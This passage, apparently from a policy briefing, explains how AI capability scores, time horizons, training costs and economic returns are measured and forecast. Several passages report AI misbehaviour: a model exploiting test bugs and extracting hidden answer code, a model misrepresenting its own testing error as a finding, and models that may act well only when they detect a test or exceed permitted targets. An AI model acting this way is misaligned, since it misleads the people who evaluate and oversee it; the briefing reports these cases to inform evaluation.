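An ECI of 174 has no everyday meaning. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead expresses ability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time.

To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve:

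ln(odds of success) = α − β × log₂(task length)

A better model has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is about 0.69, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model that completes four-hour tasks half the time would complete eight-hour tasks a third of the time and one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Its 50 percent horizon is four hours and its 80 percent horizon is one hour, so a leader needs to know which one a headline figure refers to.

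The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new contractor's work than of an experienced employee's. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. Among tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

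*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), also warns that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

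Estimates for earlier models have had wide margins of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the range for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours. That test suite had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It estimated the times for the rest, and it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks to fix this.

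Cheating can widen the range further. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and, in one task, extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if the cheating runs were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

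It is easier to establish how fast the time horizon is growing than how long it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than uncertainty in the human times does. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent.

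A leader should also be careful about treating every tenfold rise in a model's time horizon as the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks separately from their length. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

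The ECI offers a rough check on the trend. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the trend's 3.6 months. However, METR's tasks are mostly software, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on skills whose results are harder to check.

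### What the scores leave out

Much office work depends on those skills. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded them as they would grade an employee. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. That was not enough to hand over the work, because someone would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

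A month later the study covered newer models, including the two at the top of the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the standard for an employee. The sample is small and comes from one research organisation. The score may also understate progress, because Epoch AI removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay low even as models take over more of the work.

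METR also found evidence of a gap between scores and useful work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Internal work differs from METR's tasks in many ways, so dividing every horizon by 33 would be wrong, but the ratios are a good reason not to plan a workforce around the headline figure.

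Practical usefulness is rising too, though from a low level. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 2.5 percent for the best agent when the index began. The newer models also had better harnesses, which may explain some of the rise.

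Most scores also leave out the cost of each completed task. Suppose an attempt costs $4, half of all attempts succeed, and a person spends $50 worth of time checking each one. An acceptable result then costs (4 + 50) ÷ 0.5 = $108, nearly all of it for checking. If a program can do the checking for almost nothing, the cost falls to about $8. Halving the model's price would nearly halve the cost with automated checking but barely change it with human checking. Cost figures also go out of date quickly. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter.

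A score can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as invented company names or a convenient chance to break the rules. A model that recognises them might behave well only during tests, or hide an ability that would worry the testers. OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may well be better behaved, but a model that was merely better at spotting tests could get the same result. Testers can look for this by making the scenario more realistic and comparing the result with records of ordinary use.

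### Checking a performance figure

A leader's staff can catch most of these problems by asking four questions about any score that reaches them:

- Who ran the test? If it was the developer, look for an independent result that used the same harness for every model.
- Were the tasks private? If they were public before the model finished training, the score may be too high, and a result on fresh tasks is worth more.
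- What budget did the model have? Ask how many attempts it made, which tools it could use and what each task cost. Two scores are comparable only if these were similar.
- How large is the uncertainty? If the tester gives no range, ask for the number of tasks and work out a rough margin. If the ranges of two models overlap heavily, do not base a decision on which one came first.

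## Relating spending to performance

A leader deciding whether to pay for a larger model wants to know how much better it will be. Lohn used a scaling law to estimate how much each gain in programming ability would cost. Reproducing his calculation takes a few lines and shows how far anyone should trust such a scaling law.

### Lohn's calculation

The data came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI chose 23 programming problems, all from the third easiest of six difficulty levels, and had models of different sizes attempt each one many times. For each model, it averaged the logarithm of the success rate across the problems. The negative of this average shrinks along a power law as training compute grows.

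OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Lohn converted these fractions to dollars by multiplying them by the $100 million OpenAI claimed to have spent on GPT-4, and turned the logarithms back into percentages. A $10 million model would write a working program about 64 percent of the time, and a $100 million model about 74 percent. Extending the curve to $1 trillion gave just over 91 percent.

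If p is the share of programs that work and C is the cost of training, the law has the form

−ln(p) = a × C⁻ᵇ

The two lower figures determine a and b. Since −ln(0.64) is 0.446 and −ln(0.74) is 0.301, a tenfold increase in spending multiplies this measure of error by 0.301 ÷ 0.446, or about 0.675, which makes b about 0.17. Going from $100 million to $1 trillion takes four more tenfold increases, so the error falls to 0.301 × 0.675⁴ = 0.0625, and p is e^(−0.0625), or about 94 percent.

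This is three points higher than Lohn's figure. Rounding explains some of the gap, because the unrounded starting values could give anything from 93 to 95 percent. The rest probably comes from the shape of his curve, since his three figures fit better if the curve levels off at around 95 percent. Scaling laws often include a third constant for such a limit. Lohn used three constants for Meta's LLaMA models in an appendix, but he had only four models to fit and expected a lot of error.

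A difference of three percentage points in the predicted score corresponds to an enormous difference in dollars. On the two-point curve, a score of 94.4 percent would cost about $1.6 trillion, while Lohn calculated that it would cost over $1 quadrillion, more than 600 times as much. The curve is nearly flat near that score, so a tiny change in its height changes the price by orders of magnitude. It is therefore safer to estimate the score for a given budget than the budget for a given score, and safer still to stay close to the data. At $1 billion, ten times the cost of GPT-4, the two curves differ by only about two percentage points.

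An error in GPT-4's cost matters less. Using the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for its final training run lowers every dollar figure by 60 percent but doesn't change the gain from each tenfold increase in spending.

The actual record when Lohn wrote was 94.4 percent, set by people who had adapted GPT-4. Without their changes, GPT-4 scored 67 percent on the full benchmark, so they gained 27 points without training a larger model.

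### How earlier forecasts turned out

Two years earlier, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, had asked how long the growth in compute could last. From 2012, the compute used for the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than elevenfold a year. They calculated that if this trend continued, the largest model would cost $450 million at Google's cloud rates at the end of 2021, more than the estimated $13 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023, and more than the entire output of the US economy in June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would exceed US output by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would end within two to three years at the latest, and might already have ended.

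The earlier, faster growth in training compute did not last. If it had, a model released in September 2026 would have used roughly 9,000 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has still grown fivefold a year since 2020, which compounds to a factor of about 10,000.

Lohn and Musser expected further progress to depend much more on better algorithms and specialised applications. They advised governments to concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. No single model seems to have cost that much yet, but Anthropic, at its latest quarterly rate, spends that amount on compute about every four months. Some experts they cited doubted that developers could spread the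 training of a model like GPT-3 over many more chips. One of the largest models at the time used 4,480 chips. The largest known data centre now has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

In 2023, Lohn found that growth in training compute had already slowed, because a line with a bend fitted the data far better than a straight one. The time between OpenAI's models had also been doubling, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and the company said it was not training GPT-5. Another doubling would have put GPT-5 in late 2028, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, about 880 days after GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra followed 13 months later.

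Lohn was right that growth had slowed, but wrong to expect diminishing returns to keep reducing developers' interest in larger models. Developers were willing to pay steeply rising prices for gains that look modest on a benchmark, and growth settled at a lower but still very fast rate.

By 2025, people who trusted the trend of better models using more training compute were the most likely to be wrong. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training very effective. As a rough illustration, a developer that had previously spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million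 on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and it was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI predicted that the saving would not last. Once post-training made up a large share of training compute, developers could scale it up only by increasing the total, so GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. This prediction seems to have been correct. Epoch AI's upper estimates of cluster size and training time for GPT-4.5 imply about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 percent utilisation, compared with an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra.

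The models trained with the most compute are not always the most capable. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the record for training compute kept rising fivefold a year. A government that tracked only the record-setting models would have missed some of the most capable ones.

### What a tenfold increase in spending buys now

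A similar calculation from Epoch AI's current trends gives about 26 points on its capabilities index per tenfold increase in training cost, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The top score on the index rises by 14 points a year, while training costs rise 3.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.5-fold rise is 0.544 of a tenfold rise, and 14 divided by 0.544 is about 26.

Spending ten times as much on a model today would almost certainly improve it by less than the 26 points that have accompanied each tenfold rise in costs. Chips and other things also improved while costs were rising. Costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so they take about 22 months to rise tenfold, and compute grows about 19-fold in that time. Spending ten times as much today buys only ten times the compute. If the yearly gain of 14 points is credited to the fivefold yearly growth in compute instead of to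 dollars, ten times the compute adds 14 ÷ log₁₀(5), or 20 points.

Better algorithms matter more. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same score. If this efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then fivefold growth in compute has the effect of 5 × g, and

points per tenfold increase in compute = 14 ÷ log₁₀(5 × g)

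| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Equivalent growth in compute | Points from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 20 |
| 1.7-fold | 8.5-fold | 15 |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 12 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 8 |

The value of g is uncertain. Lohn and Musser reported that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with a twenty-fifth of the compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training, which is much more recent, gave a roughly tenfold gain in pre-training, but the data were limited and the size of the gain depends on the benchmark. That gain also came from a single discovery, so it is not a reason to expect another tenfold gain every year. An honest briefing would give a range of perhaps 8 to 15 points and explain that algorithmic progress is the main unknown.

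Models that don't reason provide a rough check on this range. Their top score has risen by only 6 points a year, or about 11 points per tenfold increase in cost (6 ÷ 0.544). The check is rough because these models also benefit from better algorithms and developers have moved much of their effort elsewhere.

Reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to use, because the model generates more text for each answer. Suppose two models perform equally well, but the first costs $202 million to train and 1 cent per answer, while the second costs $22 million to train and 3 cents per answer. The second saves $180 million on training, but its more expensive answers use up that saving after 9 billion questions. A small ministry will never ask that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could within months.

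Larger models cost more to run as well. Lohn derived a rule that the cost of inference grows with roughly the square root of the cost of training:

cost per thousand tokens ≈ 0.0000235 × √(training cost)

For a $100 million model, this gives about 24 cents. OpenAI was charging 12 cents for GPT-4, and Lohn estimated that a smaller design and less precise numbers could lower the cost to about 4 cents. These prices are long out of date, but the square root is still useful as a first guess. It implies that a model that costs 100 times as much to train will cost about ten times as much to run, unless its developer finds savings. Developers do find savings, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

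Money still matters, because algorithmic progress costs money too. Developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, and some of that work produces the better algorithms. A state that pays for one very large training run using published methods should expect a result near the bottom of the range. If it also funds several years of experiments, it buys some of the growth in g, but no one can say how much.

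### When the same ability gets cheaper

So far the calculation has concerned the best model available. In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) objected to measuring progress this way. They argued that record scores leave out the resources used to achieve them, and that researchers who chase records will neglect other improvements. They proposed recording each system's performance together with all the resources it needs: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network facilities and time.

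Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then looked for the systems that no other system beats on every count, a set economists call the Pareto front. Suppose model A solves 90 percent of some tasks at $10 each, and model B solves 80 percent at $1 each. Both are on the front, because A solves more tasks and B costs less. Model C, which solves 75 percent at $3 each, is not on the front, because B beats it on both counts. If a new model matches B's 80 percent at 10 cents each, the front moves a long way even though the record stays at 90 percent. The researchers count this as progress just as much as a new record.

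They tried the method on DeepMind's programs for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero played better than the first version of AlphaGo, used less compute and did not learn from human games, so the first version was no longer on the front. A later program, AlphaZero, was not on the front either. They still considered it a breakthrough because it could also learn chess and shogi, which a front for Go alone does not measure. When they applied the method to 20 systems that play Atari games, they found that researchers routinely published only the data, computation and performance. The same lack of information would hamper anyone who tried to draw the front for today's models.

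Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also separated the cost of creating a system from the cost of each use. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and 100 million people use it, development comes to $10 a person. As the number of users grows, the average cost per user approaches the cost of serving one more user. Some losses don't appear in a company's accounts because they fall on other people. When a company replaces its telephone staff with an automated menu, it saves on wages but its customers lose time, so the change may be profitable without being an improvement overall.

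Falling training costs matter to governments because they let more groups develop a given ability. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous skill costs $100 million today, which limits it to large companies and states. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, the cost falls about 4.5-fold a year. It would be about $5 million after two years and $250,000 after four. The threefold rate is an assumption, but at any plausible rate the number of groups that can afford the skill grows quickly, while most attention goes to newer, more capable models. A compute threshold fixed in FLOP would also stop covering models with this skill, because developers could reproduce it with less compute each year.

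The price of using a model can fall faster still. Stewart put the drop at 47 percent a quarter for a fixed level of performance, which would cut the price of a $1,000 job to about $79 in a year. Schools, small firms and criminals could then afford work that only large companies could pay for a year earlier. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues pointed out that the front can help people detect this kind of risk because it shows when a powerful ability has become cheap enough for malicious users.

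Staff should therefore record both the best score anyone has reached and the lowest cost of reaching a few fixed levels of performance that matter to them. These levels have to be defined by tasks, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, because an index score can change meaning when testers recalculate the index.

### Does AI now speed up its own development?

All these extrapolations assume that researchers keep improving their methods at about the same pace. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, that pace could rise, and forecasts based on past ratios of spending to performance would underestimate future performance.

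The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The evaluators spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

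METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate, which used Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

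When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later rise. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A leader who cares about the whole industry should probably give the 1.4 estimate more weight than it got in the headlines.

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so well-informed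 forecasters can underestimate the pace as well as overestimate it.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

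Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute speeds up research as well. He used a model that Greenblatt had proposed:

pace of progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Here labour includes work done by AI. If labour doubles and research compute stays the same, the pace rises by only 46 percent, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour. If both double, the pace doubles, and compute accounts for 45 percent of the growth. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, much of the speed-up still comes from spending, on experiments rather than final training runs, and restrictions on research compute would slow it.

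Records of how much code people write cannot establish how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works for the evaluators, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and coding is only part of research.

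Google reached a different conclusion about its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that Google's internal index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

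Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about models that came after the October report, or about help that had not yet shown up in the overall pace. The remark is weaker evidence than the report because it has no data behind it, but it is a reason not to assume that the October finding still holds.

For projections, the disagreement is over how fast scores will rise. If Google's finding applies to the whole industry, the top index score would keep rising by 14 points a year, from 174 in November 2026 to about 188 a year later. With a speed-up of 1.4 it would reach about 194, and with 1.9 about 201. These figures apply the speed-ups to the industry's recent trend, which differs slightly from the evaluators' baseline. At the fastest of these rates, with costs still growing 3.5-fold a year, the apparent gain from a tenfold increase in cost would rise from 26 points to 49. A newcomer with the same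 budget could not count on that gain, because part of it would come from the leading company's unreleased models and accumulated research.

The slope may not stay constant, because better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Her colleagues saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of bottlenecks, and the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers. Progress has been measured at twice its past pace, with wide error bars, but predicting another doubling requires guessing whether faster progress will speed up research further.

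A leader's staff can track the top score to see which pace is closer to the truth. After six months, the scores expected at 14 and 27 points a year would differ by about 6 points, roughly the width of the uncertainty around a single model's score. After a year they would differ by about 13 points, which would be hard to mistake for noise. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the top score rose at about 19 points a year, close to the industry-wide estimate, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. To find out whether AI or money was responsible for the pace, staff would also need to know how fast each company's research compute had grown.

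## Estimating the rewards of more capable models

A finance minister will want to know what a rise in the top score on the capabilities index is worth, whether the score rises by 14 points next year or by 27. The points have no fixed value, because a model can score much higher on a test without changing any job, while a small gain in reliability can let it take over a whole job.

### Why the same gain can be worth a lot or nothing

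Suppose a benefits office wants a model to process claims. Each claim takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time processes 36 percent of claims correctly (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step, it processes 82 percent correctly. If a correct claim saves the office $50 and a spoiled one costs $60 to fix, the office loses just over $20 a claim with the first model and gains about $30 with the second.

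The result also depends on what a mistake costs. If a spoiled claim costs $1,000, perhaps because it ends up in court, even the better model loses about $140 a claim. It would have to get nearly 99.8 percent of steps right to break even.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to work out how long a task a model can finish. If it gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

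H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 14-step task. At 99 percent accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, 693. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent would add less than one point to a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. If customers pay for finished tasks, short tests can understate the value of further spending.

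The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as the words came up. Models that did not reason before answering made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

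The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as the task proceeds. If so, agents do better on very long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant-rate curve with the same 50 percent point would predict, which makes them less useful to an employer who needs short tasks done almost perfectly.

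A model's rewards also depend on how consistently it succeeds. A model that succeeds in 80 percent of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but it will succeed all five times only 33 percent of the time. That is good enough for a mathematician who needs only one proof, but not for a payroll office, which has to be right every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their accuracy, and that larger models are often less consistent from one run to the next.

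A big improvement in a model can also be worth very little. If a task takes up a tenth of someone's week, a model that does it perfectly saves at most a tenth of their time. METR warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that a program cannot score. METR also found that the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

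### Four kinds of return

A government can hope for several kinds of return from better models, and some are much easier to measure than others.

| Return | What one can measure now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | Sales, costs and commitments of companies that publish accounts | Comparable accounts from the other developers |
| Gains to users and productivity | Output per hour, surveys of firms, experiments on single tasks | How much of any change is due to AI |
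| Tax and employment | Payrolls, unemployment and tax receipts | What would have happened without AI |
| Military or diplomatic advantage | Budgets and the number of systems in service | The effect on a war or a negotiation |

Tax receipts can fall even when a company gains. Suppose the government collects 30 percent of a worker's $60,000 annual wage, or $18,000, and a firm replaces the worker with an AI service costing $10,000 a year. The firm's profit rises by $50,000, and the government collects $10,500 of that at the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent. The government is $7,500 worse off if the worker stays unemployed, but $10,500 better off if the worker finds another job at the same pay.

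Evidence on how AI affects employment is mixed. The US Council of Economic Advisers reviewed it in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the White House's 2026 report. One study found that employment fell among people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. Another found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment, which was 4.4 percent in December 2025.

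Military advantage has no market price, and it depends on what rivals do. If two hostile states improve their targeting equally, both have spent money but may be no safer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, treats military power as one of five AI races. The others are developing the technology, adopting it across the economy, dominating the global market and avoiding a large-scale disaster. A country can lead in one race and trail in another, so a single estimate of "the benefit of AI" would hide the choice between them. Jackson also wants governments to subtract losses from accidents and misuse when they count the benefits.

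### What the figures show so far

The clearest figures are for revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Even at the slower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

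Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It mainly blamed expensive short-term compute, but also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit, but its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent.

Of the roughly $895 billion in spending commitments described earlier, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion, which would also have to cover salaries and other bills. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money. But commitments this large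 make sense only if sales keep growing. The total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The gains visible in the wider economy are much smaller. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, 2026).

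Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question. The Council's chapter reports that 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024, but that only about 10 percent of American firms were using it to produce goods and services in September 2025. It also reports that 45 percent of businesses had a paid AI subscription. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* show that a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December 2026. A briefing that compared the 78 percent with the later 25 percent would suggest that adoption had collapsed, when it had almost certainly risen.

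In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

AI sales can grow rapidly while productivity figures remain ordinary. Suppose that in a quarter of firms, AI raises output by 15 percent on tasks that fill a tenth of working hours. If those firms are typical in size, the whole economy produces about 0.4 percent more. Over two or three years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

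New technologies have also tended to raise productivity only after a delay. Firms first spend money on training, software and reorganisation, which can lower measured productivity before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But people can blame any disappointing figure on a delay, so anyone who does should name a date by which they expect the gains.

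### Why revenue is a poor measure of national benefit

Revenue can exaggerate the benefit to a country. If two companies in a lawsuit both buy AI to write longer arguments, the developer earns money from each, though the court's decision may not change. Analysts who add up companies' revenue also count some of it twice, because a start-up that builds its product on Claude pays Anthropic out of its own customers' fees. In a country without a leading developer, most of what firms spend on frontier models pays for imports.

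Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share it receives. This difference explains part of Anthropic's reported lead over OpenAI.

Revenue can also leave out most of the benefit. A firm that pays $10 for work it would have paid $100 for gains $90, but only the $10 counts as the developer's revenue. Free chatbots and open-weight models may bring their developers no revenue. Price cuts lower revenue while increasing the benefit to customers. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, which its customers kept.

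A government can measure its own gain more directly by giving a model to randomly chosen offices, comparing their output with that of other offices, and subtracting the fees and the time staff spend checking the model's work. Such a trial would take months and cover only the jobs included in it.

### How much growth to expect

The forecasts in the Council's chapter vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected AI to raise American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model gave a similar figure of 1.5 percent. Goldman Sachs expected 7 percent worldwide. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) expected 1 to 15 percent, although the Council's text gives PwC's range as 8 to 15. The highest forecast was 20 to 45 percent for the United States, from a paper by Aldasoro and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements.

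These are total gains, so staff should convert them before comparing them with yearly growth.

| Forecast | Rise in GDP after ten years | Extra growth a year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 0.7 |
| PwC | 1–15% | 0.1–1.4 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 1.8–3.8 |

For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that the whole information technology revolution raised American GDP by about 14 percent.

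Much of the disagreement is over the share of the economy's work that AI affects and the average saving on that work. Multiplying the two gives a first approximation of the gain in productivity. If AI affects 5 percent of work and saves 15 percent of its cost, productivity rises by 0.75 percent. If it affects 40 percent and saves 30 percent, productivity rises by 12 percent. Acemoglu chose low values for both. Forecasters with higher estimates also tend to expect more new kinds of work and more investment.

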